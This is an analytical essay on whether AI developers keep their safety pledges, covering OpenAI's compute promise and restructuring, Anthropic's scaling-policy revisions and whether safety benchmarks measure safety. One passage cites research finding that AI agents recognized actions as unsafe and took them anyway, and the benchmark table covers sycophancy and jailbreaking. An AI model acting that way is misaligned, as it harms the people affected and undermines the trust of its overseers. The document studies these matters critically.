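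Ten months later, after Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI told the remaining members of the team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding it and giving them other jobs in the company. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six people familiar with the team's work who said that it never received anything close to 20%. The team got far less in the regular compute budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

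OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike on X. In the reply that Kahn quotes, they thanked Leike, wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work", and defended a shift toward testing models under development rather than relying on theories about future ones. They did not say in that reply how much compute the team received.

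The six sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back vested equity from former employees who criticized it, though Altman said it had never done so. The sources' agreement is decent evidence, but they may have shared a grievance, and no outsider has the compute records.

The wording also makes the charge harder to prove than it looks. One source told Kahn that nobody had ever explained whether the promise meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it at the end. On an even schedule, the team would have been due only about 4% of the July 2023 compute by May 2024, so it could have received much less than 20% by then without the promise being broken. The refused requests and the end of the team are stronger evidence for the charge, because they suggest that nobody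 was following a schedule at all.

OpenAI could answer that its pledge was for work on a problem, not for a particular team. Goldman (2024) cited a report that OpenAI would fold the team into broader research efforts, and alignment work elsewhere in the company might count toward the pledge. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still publish the figures.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Altman, and Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, lost his board seat. That would fit Westphal and Zajac's finding about powerful chief executives. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

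#### Why the base matters

OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, not 20% of whatever it would have later. Headlines about "20% of its computing power" omit that distinction, and the gap between the two amounts widens as the company adds compute. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 100 units of compute in 2023 and triples it every year. The pledge stays at 20 units, while 20% of the developer's total compute would be 60 units in 2024 and 180 in 2025.

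| Year | Total compute (illustrative) | 20 units as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20% |
| 2024 | 300 | 6.7% |
| 2025 | 900 | 2.2% |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 0.74% |

Even if the company handed over all 20 units in 2026, they would be less than 1% of its compute that year. Spread evenly over four years, the pledge would provide five units in 2026, or 0.19%. A company could keep such a promise while safety research shrank to a negligible share of its budget. Anyone negotiating a similar pledge should ask for a share of each year's total, and for someone outside the company to see the figures.

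### Scoring many companies at once

Following one promise in detail takes weeks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check promises across a whole industry in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, on subjects such as outside testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. A company scored a point for each indicator if it had published enough by the end of 2024 to show that it had done what the indicator described.

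The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure. Wang and colleagues ignored news reports, leaks and outside analysis, and only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything. A company that describes mediocre security in a blog post may therefore score higher than one that keeps its excellent security secret. Some of the companies barely develop models of their own, so promises about protecting model weights hardly applied to them. Apple had less than six months between signing and the cutoff. The researchers acknowledge most of these problems, but argue that companies that make public promises should expect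 the public to ask for evidence.

A high total also doesn't measure whether a company kept promises outside the list. OpenAI earned the top score for a period that included the end of the Superalignment team, and the compute pledge was not among the White House commitments. The scores are most useful for finding what to ask next, such as why 11 companies had published nothing showing how they protect their models.

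### Anthropic's changing safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy poses a different problem, because the company has rewritten the promise several times. The first version, published in September 2023, committed Anthropic to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, and to pause if it could not do so in time. The second version followed in October 2024 and the third in February 2026, with smaller updates in between and since. The table lists the main commitments that Anthropic loosened. It draws on the company's own change log, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and on Williams and Freund's comparison in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organization GovAI.

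| Subject | Earlier commitment | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards are not ready, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" (2023) | Exception widened to cover rivals about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards (2024); general commitment dropped (2026) |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Every three months (2023) | Every six months (2024) |
| Theft of models by insiders | Standard leaves out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Standard leaves out all sophisticated insiders (May 2025) |
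| Theft of models by governments | Anthropic will meet a demanding security standard when its models become more capable | Recommendation for the whole industry (2026) |
| Automated AI research | Written case that risks are acceptable once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | That threshold and the duty to write the case dropped (2026) |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its tests could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, so the evidence did not persuade anyone else to act. The US government had turned toward competitiveness and away from safety rules. Some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Its underlying argument was that a developer that pauses alone falls behind less careful ones. In the July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic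 conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but called it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic loosened three rules at about the time each began to constrain it. It finished one round of tests three days late under the first version, and then doubled the interval between rounds. It narrowed the standard on insiders in May 2025, the same month it first put that standard into effect. On February 10, 2026, it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could replace an entry-level researcher, and two weeks later it dropped that threshold.

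This behavior is consistent with a company that never meant to keep its rules, but also with one that discovered a rule's flaws only when it had to apply it. The rest of the record somewhat supports the second explanation. Anthropic disclosed the late tests itself, and it met its most expensive commitment to date, a set of safeguards against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It also required itself to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to undergo an external review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose its directors, demands one. This evidence bears on Anthropic's intentions and doesn't show whether any of these measures reduce the danger.

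#### Whether open revision counts as decoupling

Williams and Freund at first disliked the third version but later came to accept it. They think Anthropic could have kept its commitment to pause and actually paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They had never thought a pause was likely.

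Other critics feel misled. Williams and Freund concede that Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding and did not correct them, and note that people still dispute how strong the commitment ever was. Meanwhile, the commitment had benefited Anthropic. Eleven other companies adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on the idea. Anthropic gained legitimacy from a rule it never had to obey, a pattern Meyer and Rowan would recognize.

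Policy–practice decoupling requires a policy that is in force but not carried out, so openly revising a policy is not, strictly speaking, decoupling. Anthropic seems to have followed each version of its policy while it applied, apart from the small lapses it reported, although most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. But a checker should also ask whether a commitment lasted until it became hard to keep. The weapons safeguards lasted that long, but the promise to pause did not, and since Anthropic never declared that the conditions for a pause had been met, nobody will learn whether it would have kept that promise. The delay in November 2026 shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a rule requiring it, when and for as long as it chooses.

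The newer commitments will be easier to keep. Anthropic calls the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects, "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. It promises only to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal because it cannot meet it. One early goal was to launch ambitious security research projects, which Anthropic could meet just by starting them. A more demanding goal, set in February 2026 according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards by January 2027. The method had to match all the participants in the company's public bug bounty. Anthropic reported success in October. It keeps the original wording and target date online, so outsiders can at least compare the result with the promise.

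## Checking whether the work serves the goal

Anthropic kept a promise when it built a method that matched its bug bounty, but that doesn't show that the method makes its models harder to misuse. Checking for means–ends decoupling requires examining the reasoning that connects the work to the goal.

### From activity to aim, link by link

The checker can start by writing down every step that has to work. Take an invented evaluator that tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Its work reduces the danger only if all of the following hold:

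1. The tests detect the ability when a model has it.
2. The report reaches someone who can delay the launch, while there is still time.
3. That person delays the launch or strengthens the safeguards because of the report.
4. The safeguards stop people who would otherwise have misused the model.
5. Those people cannot get the same help from another model.

Suppose each of the five steps has an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones worked. The chance that all five work is then about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the third step has only a 20% chance, the overall chance falls to 8%. Raising that step to 40% would double the overall chance, while better tests that raised the first step from 80% to 90% would increase it by only an eighth. These numbers are made up, but they show why the checker should look for the step least likely to work rather than the one the organization is proudest of.

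Next, the checker names a result that would show that the weak link is broken. Here, that result might be two years in which no developer changed a launch date or a safeguard after an unfavorable report. Then the checker finds out whether the evaluator looks for that result, for example by following up on each report and recording what the developer did. An evaluator that only counts its publications would not know whether anyone read them.

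Advocacy groups on either side of AI regulation also depend on a series of steps between their work and their goal. A group that wants licenses for large AI models needs the licensing agency to have staff who can judge an application. A group that opposes licenses because it believes competition makes AI safer needs small developers to put some of the money they save into safety. Either group could win every vote and still not make AI safer if the step it depends on fails.

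*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* gives the example of Nestlé, which made substantial efforts to monitor and remedy child labor among its cocoa suppliers, including local training. Many years later, child labor on the farms had not fallen substantially, according to a 2022 report by the Fair Labor Association. The policy was in use, so the failure occurred somewhere between monitoring the farms and changing what happened on them.

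### When stricter rules give worse results

In *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (2014), Frank Wijen argues that stricter rules, the obvious remedy for a gap between policy and practice, can backfire in "opaque" fields, where it is hard to see what organizations do, what causes what, and how well anything works. To get adopters to comply, standard setters in these fields write concrete, uniform rules, attach strong incentives and spread "best practices". This improves compliance, but the underlying problems have complex causes and vary from place to place, and rigid rules leave the people doing the work little room for judgment. Closing the gap between policy and practice can therefore widen the gap between means and ends, and vice versa.

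AI safety is opaque in all three ways. Suppose a law required every developer to run the same 50 tests before a launch. An inspector could confirm compliance in an afternoon. But developers would learn to pass those 50 tests, and an employee who suspected some other danger would have to finish the list before looking into it. Wijen thinks standard setters can reduce this trade-off by getting adopters to take on the goal as their own and by making room for specialized standards, but that they can't remove it. The article illustrates a theory with examples from voluntary sustainability standards, so it doesn't show how large the trade-off is in any field.

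*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* studied the social and environmental programs of four multinationals, using 81 interviews with managers and 70 documents. All four companies ranked regulators first among their sources of outside pressure, so regulatory pressure probably doesn't explain their different results. A mining company and a water utility, whose programs mostly worked, investigated local conditions and adapted their practices to them. Another mining company and a tobacco company, whose programs mostly didn't work, concentrated on standardizing practices across the company.

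Four companies are too few to show that experimenting caused the better results, and the researchers judged success partly by what managers thought of their own programs. They also point out that experiments are harder for outsiders to monitor than uniform procedures. An outsider who marks an institute down for changing its methods may be penalizing the habit that makes it effective. It is better to ask what the institute learned that led to the change.

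A symbolic policy can also begin to shape the work without anyone planning it. *The accidental implementation of an institutional ritual* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2018) studies an international nongovernmental organization whose daily practice came to follow what had been a ritual. This happened by accident, whereas researchers usually credit outside pressure when an organization brings its practice into line with its policy. Putting a policy into use is therefore not always progress. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (2024), by the same researchers, questions the standard assumption that policymakers believe in the practices they promote. If a funder asks for quarterly metrics mainly to satisfy its own board, a research group that takes the request at face value may reorganize its work around numbers nobody needs.

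### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which an AI model gets a score. Safety researchers report improvements on safety benchmarks, and developers publish the scores with new models. Both assume that a higher score means a safer model, and researchers have measured this link between the work and its goal better than any other.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a study led from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, asked whether the scores mostly reflect how capable a model is in general. If they do, a developer can raise its "safety" score by training a bigger model, which it would have done anyway. The researchers call it safetywashing when someone presents such gains as safety progress. They measured the overlap in three steps:

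1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and put the scores on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and a model's value on it is its capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 100% means the same order, 0% no relation, and −100% the reverse order.

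Where necessary, the researchers flipped a benchmark's scores so that higher always meant safer. They treated correlations below 40% as low. As an example of a high correlation, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing right and wrong in everyday situations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
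| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting prompts written to get past safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not simply repeating the user's views | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −87.5% |

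Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. More capable models were not safer overall, since they agreed with users more readily and knew more about weapons, as the last two rows show. An organization that reported only the first four rows could show steady progress while those two got worse. A high score for moral knowledge is also weak evidence of good conduct. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that AI agents in several benchmarks have recognized an action as unsafe and taken it anyway.

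The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. Let C be the model's confidence in an answer and P the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The Brier score is then the average of (P − C)² plus the average of P(1 − P). Only the first part measures calibration. The second shrinks as the model gets nearly everything right, even if its confidence is poorly calibrated, so a larger model can improve its Brier score without becoming better calibrated.

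Ren and colleagues suggest three causes of safetywashing, none of which they measured: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers want grants. Their correlations show that a benchmark could mislead, but not that an organization used it to deceive. They criticize Google DeepMind for reporting one part of a bias benchmark, BBQ, as a safety metric. That part correlated 76.8% with capability, and its designers meant it as a comparison for the rest of the test.

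#### Objections to the measurement

Readers raised two good objections under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a summary of the paper that adamk, Ren and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong. A commenter called shash42 pointed out that newer models are more capable and have probably also had more safety work. The correlation might therefore reflect the history of the field more than the benchmark itself, and somebody could lower it by choosing which models to include. adamk agreed that the correlations depend on which models are included and do not show an intrinsic or causal connection. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, noted that correlation ignores the size of the differences between models' scores. If every model scores within a point of the others, no company can advertise the gap as a big advance.

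A high correlation can also mean that a real danger shrinks as models improve. In that case the benchmark is sound, but the problem needs less dedicated work. The researchers recommend using their results to identify such problems. But they go too far when they conclude that "alignment theory", the abstract reasoning behind much safety research, is counterproductive as a guide. Their data show that such arguments were poor predictors of which benchmarks would track capability. A theorist could reply that the benchmarks were poor measures of what the theory was about.

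#### Measurements since 2024

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues, who were not involved in the policing study, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability benchmarks, in some cases negatively, than to other benchmarks with the same label. Benchmarks of refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests, often disagreed with one another. A benchmark's scoring method was a better predictor than its subject of which other benchmarks it would resemble. The researchers note that weak agreement does not prove the tests are bad, because safety concepts may have several parts.

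They also found that accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, tracks reasoning more closely than bias. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get this wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies a simpler flaw in R-Judge, which asks a model to pick out unsafe behavior in records of AI agents at work. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of records it flags that are actually unsafe. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches them all and is right 52.7% of the time. This gives it an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models. The paper also reports a strong trade-off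 between two safety benchmarks across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), which vanished when the researchers tested 18 (+0.02). Such checks are rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Even an accurate score can be far from the harm it is supposed to reflect. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% test only for risks the designers had already defined, and 79% rely mainly or solely on pass-or-fail rates. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests a model accepts by how often people make such requests. One model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 98% of test requests about self-harm and 85% of those for sexual content, which looks like a modest difference. By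 their formula, it would accept about 11 self-harm requests per million messages and about 9,000 for sexual content. (Their table implies 1,200 for the second, which does not match its own inputs.)

Some safety work passes this kind of test. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general gains in capability would predict. To get the same evidence from any organization that claims progress, a checker can ask for one model's scores with and without the safety technique. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how much more harm people can do with a model's help than without it, which is closer to the goal.

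### Two theories about safety procedures

Two conceptual papers from 2026 argue that safety procedures can hide a danger or add to it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals on the space shuttle's boosters. Each flight that returned safely made the damage look more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it unsafe. The managers who approved *Challenger*'s last flight followed the rules and believed it was safe.

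Barkett and colleagues identify four conditions behind this pattern: pressure to deliver, false comfort from past success, structures that keep warnings from the people who decide, and overseers who grow too close to those they oversee. They think AI developers now meet all four, so a company could complete every safety procedure and still be heading for disaster.

The researchers' account of the past is based on data. Investigators documented *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in detail, and a review of 33 studies found similar dynamics in every industry it covered. The researchers apply this account to AI developers by analogy, and they admit that "consistency is not proof". Because they chose three disasters as their cases, they can't tell how many organizations under the same pressures avoided one.

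They propose a way to tell this kind of decline from honest learning. A company that is learning would revise its policies after new safety information, while one that is normalizing deviance would revise them after competitors' moves. Anthropic's explanation for its 2026 revision fits both patterns, since the company cited tests that could not settle how great the danger was as well as the risk of falling behind. The dates of revisions are better evidence than the explanations, because a company chooses which reasons to give.

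Frimpong (2026) claims in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that an organization under regulatory pressure may add committees, audits and policies until nobody has clear authority to stop an AI system. In such an organization, responsibility is spread across departments, advisory bodies have no veto, outside suppliers control the technology, and layers of approval slow every response. This goes further than Meyer and Rowan's theory, in which such structures are merely detached from the work, because Frimpong thinks they can weaken control over it.

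Frimpong offers six propositions and the signs by which others could test them, but no data on whether this happens. The paper is mostly about banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies that buy AI, so the point about suppliers fits developers less well. Opponents of regulation would be wrong to cite the paper as evidence that rules backfire, and Frimpong says the framework does not argue against regulation. Groups on both sides could still use the paper's question of who can stop a launch and how many approvals that takes, and a developer could answer it with a timed drill.

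### What a fair test can demand

No evaluator, research institute or advocacy group can prove that it prevented a catastrophe, so a critic could accuse any of them of doing useless work, and donors would learn nothing from the accusation. This objection is right about the last step, from an organization's work to a prevented catastrophe. Demanding proof of that step is unfair, especially when critics demand it only of groups they dislike.

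An organization can look for evidence that the earlier steps in its plan are working. An evaluator can have a colleague train a known dangerous behavior into a model, then see whether the evaluator's tests detect it. A program that trains researchers can compare its graduates with applicants it narrowly turned down. An advocacy group can check whether anyone enforced the law it helped to pass. Passing these checks would not prove that the risk of catastrophe fell, but failing one would give the organization good reason to change its plan.

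A fair test is whether the organization has written down its reasoning, said in advance what result would change its plans, and looked for that result. Someone other than the head of the program should run that check. The test should also fit the organization's means. An institute with five employees can't run a large trial, but it can carefully examine the weakest step in its reasoning. The most convincing evidence is a program that the organization closed or redesigned after a bad result.

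Critics should have to be specific too. An organization can use data to answer the criticism "Your benchmark score rises whenever anyone trains a larger model", which identifies a particular way the work may not serve the goal, but "You can't prove you prevented anything" applies equally to everyone in the field.

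## Tracing how an organization drifts from its purpose

A checker who finds a gap between an organization's stated and actual goals also needs to find the cause, because the remedy depends on it. A second funder may help an institute whose only large funder wants different work, but it won't help if the director has stopped telling the board the truth. Social scientists have studied several ways an organization's goals can change, and each tends to leave traces in ordinary records such as budgets, contracts and staff lists.

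### Leaders, rules and powerful outsiders

In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels studied Europe's socialist parties and trade unions, above all the German Social Democrats. They campaigned for democracy, yet a few leaders ran them for many years. Michels argued that a mass party needs full-time officials who know the procedures, edit the newspapers and manage the funds. Members come to depend on these officials, who would lose their income and standing if they lost office. The officials grow cautious, because a bold policy might provoke the government into destroying the organization that employs them. Michels called the tendency toward rule by a few leaders the "iron law of oligarchy", but it has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (Lipset, Trow and Coleman, 1956) describes an American printers' union in which members regularly voted out the party in office and replaced it with its long-standing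 rival.

Rules can also replace the goal they were meant to serve. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), Robert Merton argued that large offices train staff to follow rules strictly so that their work is reliable, and that the staff then come to value the rules for their own sake. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot of Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition. US officials refused Balchen citizenship because the expedition had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence. The essay offers an explanation with examples but does not measure how often this happens.

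Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and develop a poor region. To win local support, the TVA handed its farm program to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to a lobby of better-off farmers. These allies helped protect its electricity business. In return, the farm program favored better-off farmers, and the TVA dropped a policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned. Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organization's decision-making to head off a threat. Some outsiders get only a visible role, while others get real influence over policy, often without a title.

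### Money and staff

An organization may also change course to keep a resource it needs. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, argue that an organization tends to do what an outsider wants when the outsider controls a resource it can't work without and few others could supply. Salancik tested the idea by asking large US defense contractors about their policies on employing women. Companies that depended more on government sales tended to respond more fully.

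Staff turnover can change an organization's goals even when its leaders don't change their minds. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) followed one government agency in a post-communist country over several years, using interviews, observation and documents. The agency's leaders disliked a new budgeting system that outsiders expected them to use, so they adopted it on paper and went on allocating money as before. To make the adoption look real, they hired people trained in the new methods. The newcomers believed in the system, and as they grew in number and moved into senior posts, the agency began to use it.

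Turnover narrowed the gap in the agency Tilcsik studied, but it could widen the gap at an AI safety institute if people who joined for the pay replaced people who joined for the mission. Tilcsik's study describes in detail how turnover can change the gap, but it covers only one agency, so it can't establish how often this happens.

The table lists what to look for, with innocent explanations to rule out.

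| Mechanism | Traces in the records | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders protect their position | Long tenures, directors whom the chief executive chose, bad news missing from board papers | Few people are qualified for the jobs |
| Rules become ends | Reports that count completed steps, procedures that outlast their purpose | A regulator requires the procedure |
| Powerful outsiders gain a say | A new partner or director, then a reversal on a policy that person disliked | New evidence persuaded everyone |
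| Dependence on a resource | Conditions in contracts and grants, new work that begins soon after the money arrives | The organization had already planned the work |
| Staff turnover | Departures concentrated in certain teams, job advertisements that ask for different skills | The organization is simply growing |

Dates help separate the second column from the third. If an institute's minutes show it discussing a policy program a year before a policy funder appears, the funder probably didn't cause the program.

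### OpenAI looks for money, 2015–2018

Musk's lawsuit put emails, diary entries and sworn testimony about OpenAI into the public record. Each side chose what to show, and Musk owns a competing company, so documents written at the time deserve more weight than the 2026 testimony about them.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), Musk told them to announce a $1 billion commitment and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. OpenAI raised $137 million in cash, less than 14% of the announced sum. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) adds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google also gave it computing credits and discounts worth at least $100 million in total.

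In July 2017, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI should go from 600 to 5,000 graphics chips, at a cost of up to $18 million over the next year. He also thought that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion in hardware. Donors could plausibly have paid $18 million but not $10 billion. Nine days later, Brockman proposed that OpenAI stay a nonprofit through the end of 2017 and become a for-profit company in 2018. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes both emails and shows that Musk registered a company for the purpose that September.

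By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted majority ownership and control, and the others refused. He held back funding during the talks, and Reid Hoffman, another donor, covered salaries. Musk left in February 2018.

The trial also revealed how Brockman saw the nonprofit in 2017. That September, a colleague told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with it. Two months later, Brockman wrote in a private note that OpenAI's leaders could not say they were committed to it, and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B corp is a company with a social purpose.) Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported that the judge cited the note when she sent the case to trial. The note shows that at least one leader knew an assurance to Musk might be false, but not that anyone gave up on safe AI. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had attached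 no conditions to his donations and that nobody had promised OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

### Capped profits and Microsoft, 2019–2023

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a new company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could profit up to a cap, and anything beyond it would go to the nonprofit. The first investors, who put in a little over $100 million, could receive up to 100 times their money. Most of the staff of about 100 moved to the company. The announcement, *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019), said that OpenAI would work "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to produce a return only after it had created safe AGI.

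Four months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercializing technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license its technology but did not have to, and would refuse any license that went against its mission. OpenAI released its first product in 2020. By 2023, Microsoft had invested $13 billion, including $10 billion that year.

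The profit caps changed too. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, collects public information about them. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and in 2021 Altman said they were down to single digits. But in 2023 The Information reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in under four years. OpenAI had not confirmed this when the post appeared. Musk argued that Microsoft's 2023 investment had removed the caps altogether, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). But Altman's May 2025 letter to employees still referred to "our current complex capped-profit structure", which is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim.

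### The attempt to end nonprofit control, 2024–2025

By late 2024, investors had a direct interest in OpenAI restructuring. Those who had just invested $6.6 billion could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not reorganize within two years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming reports, OpenAI details plans to turn into a for-profit company* (2024). In March 2025, OpenAI agreed on a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank, but had to restructure by the end of the year to receive the full amount.

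On December 27, 2024, OpenAI published its plan for the company to become a public benefit corporation and run the business itself, while the nonprofit would hold shares and do charitable work. One reason it gave was that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". On May 5, 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring closed on October 28. The table compares the three arrangements.

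| | March 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board | The company | The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors |
| Returns to investors | Capped | No cap | No cap |
| The nonprofit's share | Everything above the caps | Shares, at a value that independent advisers would set | 26%, and a warrant for more shares |

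The Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The warrant is a right to additional shares, which become significant if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how much the company eventually earns for its owners. Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps added up to $1 trillion and that investors and employees would have been paid first. If the company paid out $800 billion in total, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old terms and $208 billion from a 26% stake. If it paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the old terms and $2.6 trillion under the new ones, before counting the warrant. With these caps, the old terms are better for the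 nonprofit if the total payout is above about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit therefore gave up part of its claim on enormous profits for a surer share of smaller ones. The old terms were most generous if AGI transformed the economy, which is the case OpenAI's original mission was about.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that OpenAI's nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023 and 2025 without properly evaluating what it got in return. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his opinions assumed that they could prove their version of the facts. The nonprofit's stake had grown to an estimated $200 billion, and OpenAI's lawyer asked Schizer whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

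### Which mechanisms fit OpenAI

Dependence on a resource fits the record best. OpenAI could not do the work it had chosen without computing power, and few backers could supply enough of it. OpenAI wrote that by 2020 it had to show investors that its technology could earn money before AGI, and added, "So we built our first product." This is unusually direct evidence, since organizations rarely say they began a new activity because funders needed to see it. The dates also fit. In March 2019, OpenAI's stated policy was to focus exclusively on research, and the product came the year after Microsoft invested.

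The need kept growing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) reported Brockman's testimony that OpenAI spent roughly $30 million on computing in 2017 and expected to spend $50 billion in 2026. That one year's spending would be five times what OpenAI had once expected the whole project to cost. Part of it goes to serving customers, so the business that OpenAI built to fund its research now also needs funding.

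There is also some evidence for Michels's explanation. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman's stake in the company is worth almost $30 billion and that he wrote in his journal in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Still, a leader can want to be rich and also believe in the mission, and the 2017 forecasts of computing needs came before anyone at OpenAI held shares. Michels also stressed that leaders control what others in the organization know. Tasha McCauley, who was on the board that fired Altman in November 2023, testified that its members had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Altman returned within days, and McCauley left the board. Her testimony needs support from documents because she was describing a dispute that the board lost.

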